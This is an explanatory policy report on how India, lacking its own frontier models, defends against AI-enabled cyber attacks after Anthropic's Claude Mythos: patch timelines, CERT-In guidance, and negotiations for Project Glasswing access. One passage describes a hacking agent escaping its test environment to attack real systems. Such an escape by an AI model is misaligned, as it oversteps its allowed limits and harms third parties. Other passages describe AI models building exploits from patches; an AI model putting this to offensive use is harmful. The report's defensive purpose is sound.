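# How governments can respond to cyber threats from AI models built abroad, and what India can do

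## What changes when the most capable AI models are built in another country

Governments protect computer networks mainly through their powers over people and companies on their own territory. But the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws come from a few American companies, and Chinese developers publish models some months behind them for anyone to download. Most other countries have no authority over these developers but still have to defend themselves against the attacks their models make possible.

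On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a line of models with strong cyber capabilities, but did not release it to the public. Within three weeks, India's Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman chaired a meeting at which the government told banks to secure their systems, Rimjhim Singh reported in *Why Indian govt is warning banks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*.

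India is a very large user of digital services but a small producer of frontier AI models. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) counts 971 million internet subscribers, and 18.3 billion digital payments in March 2025 alone. Much of this activity depends on a few shared systems. *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft* (Devanny and Laudrain, 2025) names two that make attractive targets: the biometric identity system Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface. After two years, the government's ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion) AI Mission had not created the sovereign models India wants, according to Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*. So India is probably too big a market for a developer to ignore, but it has no comparable models of its own to use if a developer refuses it access.

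### How a flaw becomes an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. After finding one, an attacker has to trigger it at will, usually by making the program crash. A crash shows that the flaw is real and reachable, but by itself it gives no control over the machine. For that the attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system. An exploit often chains several steps together because modern operating systems have defences against the usual tricks. The attacker must then find machines that run the vulnerable software, deliver the exploit to them and avoid notice.

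A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. The software's maker publishes it, but it protects a system only once someone installs it there. A vulnerability that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed is called a zero-day. Once the patch is out, the vulnerability is called an N-day, and machines without the patch are in the "patch gap".

Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes how they compare the program before and after the update, locate what changed, and work out the flaw from the change. This used to be slow work that few specialists could do, and the delay gave defenders time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days (flaws that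 are already publicly known) took a month or more to exploit.

AI most clearly shortens the delay between the release of a patch and a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from published patches in hours. They were testing their own company's model in laboratory conditions (for the Firefox browser, on its JavaScript engine alone), and they acknowledge that choosing targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection still take time. In an April 2026 advisory, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, listed other capabilities to watch for. According to The Indian Express' *CERT-In outlines safeguards for Indian orgs, MSMEs*, which reproduces the list, they include automated scouting of internet-facing systems, convincing phishing messages in many languages and the planning of movement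 inside a network. CERT-In's list doesn't include estimates of how much time a model saves at each step. The agency advised assuming that attackers could exploit any new critical vulnerability in common software "within hours, not weeks".

Installing patches has not sped up to match. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, is relatively fast by current standards, but according to Xiao and colleagues it takes seven days to send a patch to 90 per cent of a fleet and eleven to force a restart. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have to wait for fixed maintenance windows. The number of patches to install is also growing, because AI finds more flaws for makers to fix. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Britain's cyber agency had told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates. New Zealand's agency says in NCSC's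 *Frontier AI* (2026) that scanning their own code with AI helps organisations only if they can then weed out false alarms, decide which flaws matter and repair them.

Frontier models do not account for all of the acceleration. According to an industry report cited by Mint, the average time cyber attacks took to exploit an unknown vulnerability fell from 745 days in fiscal year 2021–22 to 44 days in 2025–26. The latter year ended on 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

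### Four routes to harm

The most familiar danger is a criminal or a hostile state misusing a closed model, one that the developer runs on its own servers. The developer can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts, and its own government can order it to do so. India has no authority over either of them, and has power over the attacker only if the attacker is within its reach. Evidence of such misuse has been building. *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, from Singapore's cyber agency, CSA, reported no indication at the time that anyone was abusing the new capabilities. Business Standard's *Govt plans empowered and unified command centre to tackle AI risks* quotes Anthropic as writing on 3 June 2026 that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic added that its old ways of separating high-risk from low-risk users no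 longer worked as well, which weakens the developer's control because that control depends on recognising dangerous customers. Keeping a model from the public does not guarantee that it is out of attackers' reach either. Singh reported that Anthropic has indicated that someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos during testing.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model. Free attack tools spread in the same way. The developer, and perhaps its government, can prevent this before the model is published, but nobody in India or anywhere else can do so afterwards. Navin Kumar Singh, India's national cyber security coordinator, warned in May 2026 that open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could be widely available within six to nine months, according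 to Asianet Newsable's *Cyber Resilience* (2026). Mint reported that in July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry), told reporters that the "open-source and other models" CERT-In was testing could deliver about 60 per cent of Mythos's performance. He was describing a tool for defenders, but attackers can download the open models just as easily.

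AI agents can also cause harm without anyone intending an attack. An agent is a model connected to tools that plans and carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers test how well their agents can hack, and an agent that escapes its test environment may go on to attack real systems. Developers are responsible for containing their agents, and no Indian official has the authority to inspect the facilities where they do this. Victims may not notice a breach. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that, according to a CERT-In statement in October 2026, most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know they had been breached.

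The remaining danger comes from a precaution, the restricted access programme, in which a developer gives a powerful model only to organisations it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, some in every major operating system and web browser. Indians use those products too, so they benefit once they install the patches. They don't benefit when the software is used only in India, such as a bank's in-house application or a state government's portal, because defenders abroad have little reason to scan it. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a country that installs patches late can be more exposed for a while than it was before the flaws were found. Anthropic could reduce these risks by admitting Indian defenders, if the American government allowed it. India cannot compel either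 of them, but it has jurisdiction over late patching and unchecked local software.

### The levers that remain

A government in this position has six levers, and they differ mainly in whose cooperation they need.

A country can protect its own systems without foreign consent. This is also the only measure that helps on all four routes, because a patched machine resists the exploit whether a criminal or a stray agent sends it. Patching does little against a zero-day that no defender has found, so New Zealand's agency tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in. It advises them to take systems off the internet where possible, watch for unusual behaviour and have an incident response plan. All of this requires money and skilled staff, and patching often means taking a service down.

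A government can also test models itself. It can start immediately with an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's permission to get more access to a closed model than a paying customer has. Officials can use the results to learn what attackers will soon be able to do and to question a developer's claims, but testing doesn't fix vulnerabilities.

Asking the developer is the quickest way to get access to a restricted model, early warning of its findings or an account of an incident. The developer may refuse, and even if it agrees, its own government may overrule the decision.

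Only the government that imposed a restriction can lift it, so negotiating with that government is a separate option from negotiating with the companies. Indian agencies had access to Mythos for a time in 2026 but lost it when the United States restricted foreign use. In July, Krishnan said India was in talks with both the American government and the companies (Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). Even a close American ally has reason to worry about depending on American models. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, discusses how the United Kingdom can reduce this dependence.

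A government's only formal power over a foreign developer is to make laws. India can require companies that want to sell to Indians to report incidents or submit models for testing, for example. This power depends on how much a company wants to sell in India. A developer that dislikes the terms can keep its best model out of the country, which would leave Indian defenders further behind. Such a law also would not stop a foreign attacker from using a downloaded model.

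Finally, a country can build models or host them. Building is the only way to get a capable model that nobody abroad can withdraw, but it is slow and expensive. Hosting means running somebody else's model on domestic servers, which keeps sensitive data in the country. Krishnan said the government would have to process sensitive material on its own premises. But if the model is closed, its owner still decides whether India gets it and the next version.

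### Who does what in India

Responsibility for cybersecurity in India is spread across several ministries, and for years the rules did not settle which of them was in charge. Bharadwaj describes turf wars, including reports that the home ministry wanted to take over CERT-In. On 27 September 2024, the government reassigned responsibilities through the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) (Three Hundred and Seventy Seventh Amendment)* (2024). The Department of Telecommunications is responsible for the security of telecom networks, the home ministry for cyber crime, and the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister, for "overall coordination and strategic direction". The IT ministry is responsible for the cybersecurity matters that the Information Technology Act assigns to it and for supporting other ministries, though Bharadwaj reads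 the amendment more broadly, as giving it all matters of cybersecurity. None of the four entries mentions AI.

The national cyber security coordinator works inside the Secretariat. He advises the prime minister, coordinates the ministries and drafts national strategy. A task force under his office began work on a strategy in 2019, but it was still unpublished in September 2025.

CERT-In is part of the IT ministry and has its legal basis in section 70B of the Act. It collects incident reports, issues alerts and advisories, and maintains a list of approved firms that audit government websites. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report an incident within six hours of detecting it. The six hours do not start until the organisation notices the intrusion, and CERT-In said in October that most companies targeted by AI models and agents had not noticed the intrusions. According to Bharadwaj,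 CERT-In has no enforcement or investigative functions, although Business Standard calls it the government's cybersecurity enforcement agency.

The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) looks after computer systems whose failure would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health, in sectors such as banking, power, telecoms, health and transport. Its mandate comes from section 70A of the same Act. It issues threat warnings, sets guidelines and regularly publishes a list of flaws in the products these sectors use, with the available patches. Accounts differ on who oversees it. Devanny and Laudrain place it under the coordinator, while Bharadwaj, writing five months later, says the National Technical Research Organisation, a signals-intelligence agency, houses and directs it.

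Sector regulators add their own rules. The Reserve Bank of India has a cybersecurity framework for banks, and the Central Electricity Authority has drafted regulations for power companies. Telecom operators must report a breach within six hours and describe its extent within 24 hours.

A large bank that finds an intruder may therefore deal with CERT-In over the report, the Reserve Bank over its defences, the NCIIPC if the affected systems count as critical, and the police over the crime. The home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre may also help if the investigation crosses state lines. These roles make sense in an ordinary breach, but if the intruder turns out to be an American company's test agent, it is much less clear which agency should contact the company. In June 2026 unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government planned a unified command centre for AI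 threats under the IT ministry, with powers from an AI law that the ministry was still preparing.

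## India's defensive measures after Claude Mythos

India began with measures that needed no foreign consent. *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met with the banks on 23 April 2026. According to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), she asked the Indian Banks' Association for a coordinated mechanism to respond to the new threats. She told banks to hire the best security specialists available and to report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately. She also wanted banks and government agencies to share threat intelligence in real time, so that other banks would have warning when one was attacked.

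The chairman of the State Bank of India, who heads the association, would lead banks in looking for vulnerabilities and reviewing their dependence on suppliers, according to Editorji's *FM Sitharaman says Indian banks must build new defences*. Sitharaman said this was not a new committee. Suppliers belong in the review because a bank that patches all its own machines can still lose payments if a supplier is breached. BCG's *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), written with the non-profit Data Security Council of India (DSCI), describes a ransomware group that broke into a technology company through an unpatched server in July 2024 and disrupted payments at about 300 cooperative and rural banks that shared the company's services.

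Telecom operators have the same problem with their equipment makers. Communications minister Jyotiraditya Scindia called an unscheduled meeting with operators and academics to review the industry's readiness, and operators were due to submit action plans at a second meeting, according to TelecomLive's *AI models raise telecom cyber threat concerns in India*. TelecomLive's *Telcos step up vendor checks as Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ flags new cyber risks* reported that Bharti Airtel's chief technology officer said the company was discussing with suppliers what needed fixing. In June CERT-In issued guidelines for equipment makers, covering AI-assisted security testing, monitoring and patch management.

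### What CERT-In told organisations to do

CERT-In published its advisory CIAD-2026-0020 on 26 April, three days after the bankers' meeting. On 25 May it published 38 pages of recommendations, the *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Most of the measures in both documents predate Mythos. They target the steps an attack has to go through, so they work whichever model the attacker uses.

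An exploit has to reach the vulnerable program, so the advisory, which Business Standard quotes at length, tells organisations to close unneeded ports, take production systems off the public internet unless they strictly need to be there, and keep an up-to-date list of those that remain. It also tells them to strengthen or replace old VPN appliances, which staff use to connect from outside and which have to face the internet to work. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that the security company observed attacks on 37 N-days and 52 zero-days in security and perimeter software in 2025. Flashpoint also says that most large organisations are lucky to have an accurate inventory of even a quarter of their assets, so keeping the list may be the hardest of these instructions to follow.

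An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so the password alone isn't enough. Accounts without it were behind 43.9 per cent of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 responded to, according to Rallies' *Rapid7 Report* (2026). But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes attackers who get around this check by phoning IT help desks or stealing the tokens that keep a user logged in.

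CERT-In also tells organisations to plan for attackers getting in. Dividing a network into isolated segments stops someone who breaks into an office laptop from moving straight on to the payment servers. The blueprint recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour as well as known malware. An AI model can rewrite a malicious program until it no longer matches any stored signature, but the program still has to do something suspicious, such as copying a customer database at night. If everything else fails, organisations can recover from backups that nobody can alter. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups, so ordinary copies on the same network are no longer enough.

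The blueprint recommends software bills of materials, which list the components inside each program, so that organisations can quickly find out which systems contain a newly announced flaw. A bank that buys its software may not know which open-source libraries the supplier used, and without a list it has to ask each supplier and wait. Fewer than 17 per cent of the security chiefs in BCG's survey were highly confident that they could see these dependencies.

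The advisory tells organisations to monitor and restrict traffic from their networks to known AI services, an instruction that does depend on the model. Doing so limits what employees upload and may disrupt malware that queries a language model while running. Kutscher gives two examples of such malware. The measure does not affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

CERT-In sets a 60-day timetable for these measures. In the first week, an organisation should identify its critical and internet-facing systems, patch critical and known exploited vulnerabilities, introduce multi-factor authentication for critical access and turn on logging. Simulated attacks and automated responses come in the second month. A large bank that has already done most of this work could follow the schedule, but an organisation that doesn't yet know which systems it has probably couldn't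 finish the first week's tasks on time.

CERT-In already had a shorter document for small firms, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)*, dated 1 September 2025, seven months before Mythos. None of its 45 recommendations mentions AI. They include licensed antivirus software, firewalls, regular patches, locking accounts after three to five failed logins, and keeping encrypted backups offline and off-site. The document sets no deadline for patching. Some of the advice, such as guards and biometric locks for server rooms, suits a medium-sized manufacturer better than a five-person shop.

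The controls for small firms also include keeping logs for at least 180 days. That is twice the 90 days that Kutscher calls standard, but he describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. A firm with only 180 days of logs that discovered such an intruder at the end of their stay would have no record of how they got in.

### Can anyone patch within 24 hours?

In its April advisory, CERT-In told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours of release, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Indian Firms And Individuals Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). A month later, the blueprint replaced this single deadline with a graded scale, which CERT-In calls "indicative".

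| Type of flaw | Time allowed | What CERT-In accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours where feasible | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure |
| Critical and exposed to the outside | 1 day | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure |
| Known exploited, on internal systems | 1 day | Patch or mitigate, unless other documented controls compensate |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days | Patch or mitigate |
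| High severity | 5 days | Patch or mitigate, according to risk |

The third column makes the scale much more practical than the April instruction, because an organisation that can't test a patch in a day can often block outside access to the affected program in an hour. The law firm JSA's summary, *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), mentions only patching for critical exposed flaws, which makes the deadline look stricter than it is.

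Staff capacity is still a problem. Suppose an operator receives 10 critical patches a week but has the staff to install only 6. After 12 weeks, 48 patches are outstanding. If the operator installs them in order of arrival, the next patch waits eight weeks and misses the 24-hour limit by almost two months, even though staff worked at full capacity throughout.

Suppose the operator's staff have 60 hours a week and each patch takes 10 hours, five for testing and five for installation. The operator can retire software so that it needs fewer patches, or it can speed up testing.

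| Change | Patches needed per week | Patches installed per week | Outstanding after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| Retire software that needs 2 patches a week | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Halve the testing time | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Retiring a program removes the need to patch it. Taking it off the internet still leaves patches to install, but they become less urgent, and a flaw can move from the one-day class to the three-day or five-day class. Banks could also shorten testing by working together. Many use the same suppliers, so the Indian Banks' Association could arrange for one bank to test a patch for shared software and circulate the result. The others would only have to test their own modifications and connections.

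Even an operator with no backlog can miss the deadline. If all eight of a week's patches arrive on Monday and the staff can install eight in a five-day week, they will finish fewer than two that day. Meeting the 24-hour limit by installation alone would take about five times the average capacity. The realistic approach is to install the patches for known exploited and internet-facing flaws first, and to restrict access to the other affected systems until they are patched. This carries some risk, because an attacker with a model like Mythos may turn one of the waiting patches into an exploit within hours.

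Indian banks appear to be a long way from 24 hours. The security chief of a mid-sized private bank told BCG that patching and other changes take one to three months. Delays are similar elsewhere. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* cites an average of 74 days to fix a high-severity flaw, a figure from the security company Edgescan's 2025 report.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

The DSCI and BCG study also includes the fall from 745 days to 44 that Mint reported, and credits it to Flashpoint. Flashpoint's table gives the figures for calendar years 2020 and 2025, not the fiscal years Mint gave. The figures are the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first observed exploitation, so the flaws were already public, not unknown as Mint described them.

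Mandiant's figure for 2025 is minus seven days. The company counts from the release of the patch, so the number is negative when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values as 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. Flashpoint counts from a different event, and its analysis covers N-days, while Mandiant's average includes zero-days.

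The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit one flaw 58 days before its patch and three others 10 days after, the average is minus seven days, although prompt patching would have protected against three of the four. A patch can also help after a zero-day attack. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the fix and three more exploited afterwards. Patching quickly protected organisations from those three.

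Rapid7 (2026) uses a third measure, the median time from a serious flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Rallies reports that this fell from 8.5 days to 5. A few very old flaws can raise an average by months but barely affect a median, so the median is probably a better guide to how long an organisation has once a flaw is likely to attract attackers. Five days is far less than the one to three months at the mid-sized bank.

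It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Almost two-thirds of the fall to 44 days, which BCG presents as an effect of AI, had happened by 2023, when models were much weaker. Flashpoint itself points to researchers who publish working exploit code, which attackers can use without changes. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of how the flaws are grouped. If Flashpoint sorts them by year of disclosure, which its post does not specify, late attacks have had five years to raise the average for flaws from 2020, but only months for those from 2025.

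These figures all describe the period before Mythos. They support fast patching, but they can't show whether 24 hours is the right limit when attackers have such a model.

### What is binding, and who complies

Most of what CERT-In issued in April and May is advice. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) explains that the advisory lacks the statutory force of the agency's April 2022 Directions, and JSA describes the blueprint as guidance. The six-hour reporting duty is binding because it comes from the 2022 Directions. Small firms must also follow it, but the yearly audit against the 15 controls is optional for them.

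In practice, the line between advice and obligation is less clear. Khaitan & Co says that CERT-In has previously required organisations to show that they followed relevant advisories, and that regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as benchmarks. A company that ignored the 24-hour instruction and then suffered a breach might have to explain why it had not complied. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to stress this risk, but draft changes to the rules for online intermediaries also provide for compliance with advisories.

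Sector regulators can go further by imposing binding requirements. The rules summarised in the Department of Telecom's *Telecom Cyber Security* require telecom companies to comply with the government's security directions and standards, including the deadlines for implementing them. Scindia's ministry could therefore make the operators' action plans mandatory. The New Indian Express' *Fear is the key* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank issued binding cybersecurity directions in July and in October demanded proof that lenders were implementing them. That demand matters more than another advisory would because banks must show what they have done.

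The government's figures mostly measure activity. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament on 30 July that CERT-In had held ten exercises in June and July on resilience against AI-driven attacks. They drew 1,470 participants, about four per organisation, from 345 organisations in power, telecoms, banking, transport, health and other sectors, according to ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). Exercises can reveal gaps, such as staff not knowing who may disconnect a server at night, but the report of Prasada's answer gives no results, and attendance doesn't show whether an organisation patches faster.

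The finance ministry also reviewed the cyber resilience of state-owned banks at a meeting in late May, along with profits, lending and government schemes, according to News On AIR's *DFS Secretary reviews performance of Public Sector Banks in New Delhi* (2026).

A survey of 42 security chiefs in Indian finance, published by BCG and DSCI in May, gives a baseline but is too early to reflect the new measures. In every area of control, fewer than half were confident that they were ready for an AI-enabled breach. Although 43 per cent said attackers were already moving faster than their defences, only 19 per cent had raised their security budgets by more than a tenth in response. CERT-In could collect more useful figures through its approved auditors, starting with the share of critical patches that organisations install within a day and how long the remaining patches take.

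### The alert over Aadhaar and UPI

On 2 December America's National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. The warning also mattered to India because it concerned the mathematics that protects Aadhaar, UPI and most other online systems, and ordinary patching could not fix a weakness in that mathematics.

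The NSA said that some frontier AI companies had privately shared research that could affect the security of existing cryptography, according to Amar Ujala's *AI से खतरे में आधार-UPI का डेटा*. The agency did not describe the research and later clarified that it posed no immediate, widespread threat to current encryption. Outside cryptographers can't check that assessment because the research is private. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the NSA's advice in a joint statement that ETV Bharat's *Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduces, but companies that develop or sell the technology are not independent judges of it.

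A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had found a possible attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The New Indian Express calls the attack theoretical, which in cryptography usually means that it needs fewer steps than the designers intended but still more than any real computer could carry out. Governments were urging people to move to these standards faster. That can still be sensible despite the possible attack, because a large enough quantum computer would certainly break the older methods.

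Indian officials said they would give Aadhaar and UPI special attention and work more closely with the bodies that run them, according to The Daily Jagran's *India Moves To Protect Aadhaar And UPI As US NSA Raises Alarm*. Amar Ujala reported that an IT ministry expert panel recommended gradually switching India's digital certificates and electronic signatures to ML-DSA, one of the new American standards.

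ML-DSA is a signature method that proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but it does not keep the message secret. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. To protect against this, systems need a new way of agreeing on secret keys. Aadhaar data probably needs this first, because a stolen fingerprint record is still useful in twenty years, while a UPI payment approval matters for seconds.

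Work on Aadhaar had begun before the alert. Neelkanth Mishra, who chairs the authority that runs Aadhaar, said in September that the authority was starting on post-quantum cryptography, according to The Tribune's *“Facing 100 cyberattacks everyday”, says Neelkanth Mishra* (2026). Amar Ujala reported that DSCI's chief executive, Vinayak Godse, put the target at around 2029 for critical sectors and 2032 for the others. Given what Anthropic's models found, the agencies doing this work should buy systems that let them replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. The Bank of England is already working on this ability with British financial firms.

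## India's request for access to Claude Mythos

While Indian banks were following CERT-In's instructions, the government was trying to get access to Mythos so that Indian defenders could find flaws in their systems before attackers did. Access required joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted access programme, and the American government has a say in which foreign organisations may join.

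### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners that build and maintain software many others depend on, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. In June it announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Aadhaar would easily meet that standard, but new partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they can use the model.

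Partners mainly use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. Many also use it to write patches and to check new code before release. One partner bank used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

A partner that owns the software can fix a flaw and send its customers an update. Repairs take longer in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has been scanning this software itself. When it finds a flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists, then sends the maintainers a detailed report. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

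Anthropic's figures for open-source software on 22 May show how many flaws reach each stage. "Serious" here means of high or critical severity.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers found them to be real | 1,587 |
| The checkers found them to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers as serious | 530 |
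| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because the maintainers wanted them unchecked. Maintainers had patched only one in seven, partly because many reports were recent. But several maintainers also said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The better-known figure of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities covers what Anthropic and its partners found together in the first weeks. Anthropic has withheld most of the details because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders can't check the total. In the open-source sample, the checkers agreed with the model that a flaw was real and serious in 62 per cent of cases. If the 10,000 include many unchecked findings, the true number could be much lower, though still very large.

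### From exclusion to access

Anthropic's first group of partners included no Indian institution, as the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa complained in India Currents in April. The IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, then met Anthropic's representatives to ask for access. Anthropic told Indian authorities that the American government would decide who got Mythos and when, according to *Mythos threat*, a late-May Bloomberg report by Roy, Bhatia and Sen.

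India's foreign ministry therefore raised the request with American officials. It wanted a secure installation, preferably inside India, and the government had already chosen a facility where it could test the model on sensitive data. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said Washington was looking at some of India's requests but would not say which.

The 2 June expansion included fewer than ten Indian entities, public and private, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the entities disclosed the names. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* named four government bodies: CERT-In, the NCIIPC, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre and the telecom department's Digital Intelligence Platform. That month, The Indian Express described CERT-In only as a contender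 for access.

On 12 June the American government restricted access to Mythos, and it is unclear what India lost. Aryan reported that the four bodies had received access and that the restriction halted it, while Mint wrote in mid-July that India had yet to get an official licence. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said on 3 July that India was talking to its American counterparts to get access to Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that ten days later he spoke of a formal process still under negotiation. These accounts would be consistent if Anthropic had admitted the agencies but the restriction came before they met its security requirements, in which case India lost its access before anyone there had used the model.

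Washington began lifting the restriction on 1 July, but CERT-In's access was not reported until 3 and 4 November. The reports cited unnamed officials, who did not explain what had led to the access. The reports mentioned only CERT-In, so it is not known whether the other three agencies also have access.

### Why CERT-In is testing slowly

IT ministry sources told the news agency PTI that CERT-In would first learn about the model's capabilities and risks. They said "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency was running small, controlled experiments on limited data and was not letting Mythos scan sensitive systems extensively. Mythos runs on third-party servers, and CERT-In does not want to send large amounts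 of government and critical infrastructure data to a system it has little control over.

The worry makes sense because the model has to read a program's code or interact with the running system to find flaws. Any code that CERT-In submits therefore goes to somebody else's servers, which also produce a list of weaknesses that may include working exploits. Anyone who obtained that list could attack the system until its owner fixed the flaws. According to Free Press Journal's summary, the tests take place in an isolated environment. Isolation can protect CERT-In's other systems, but the test material still reaches the outside servers.

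Anthropic's work for American intelligence makes the risk harder to dismiss. On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations. The Financial Times's source said the model would be useful against countries such as China or Iran.

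Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic gives the NSA its customers' code. They do show the company working closely with an agency that breaks into foreign networks, and an American court can order an American company to hand over data it holds. Anthropic has refused to allow its own government certain uses of its models, and it is suing over the Pentagon's later decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But The Indian Express describes those uses as mass surveillance of American citizens and lethal autonomous drones, and refusing them would not protect Indian government code.

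But the NSA doesn't need CERT-In's cooperation to use Mythos against India. It can examine widely used software and probe any Indian system reachable from the internet. If CERT-In withholds code, it protects only what outsiders can't learn in these ways and gives up the chance to find the flaws first.

CERT-In could therefore decide system by system what to submit. Open-source components are already public, so it loses little by submitting them. For a public portal, it could remove passwords, encryption keys and citizens' records and submit only the code, since a model can check Aadhaar's login software without seeing anyone's fingerprints. The owner should have staff ready to fix whatever the model finds, because attackers could use the list of flaws until they are fixed. Code from classified or disconnected networks should probably stay off foreign servers. CERT-In can test that code with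 open-weight models on its own machines, though they will miss more flaws.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI runs a similar but much larger programme called Daybreak. By September it had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals of security work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which can develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks.

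OpenAI tested its models on requests that included chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red-tier model, completed 95 per cent of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, used through the Blue tier, completed 2 per cent, according to Shivam (2026) in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. A defender can find and patch a flaw without an exploit, so Blue is enough for much routine work. Red matters when a team has to prove a flaw is dangerous, for example to persuade a power company to shut down a system and repair it.

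OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity, security skills and intended use, and accepts only organisations into Red. Users may test systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but they may not share their access. CERT-In could therefore test a state government's portal with permission, but it could not let the state's staff use its account. A single approved agency would soon become a bottleneck, because it would have dozens of states and ministries to cover.

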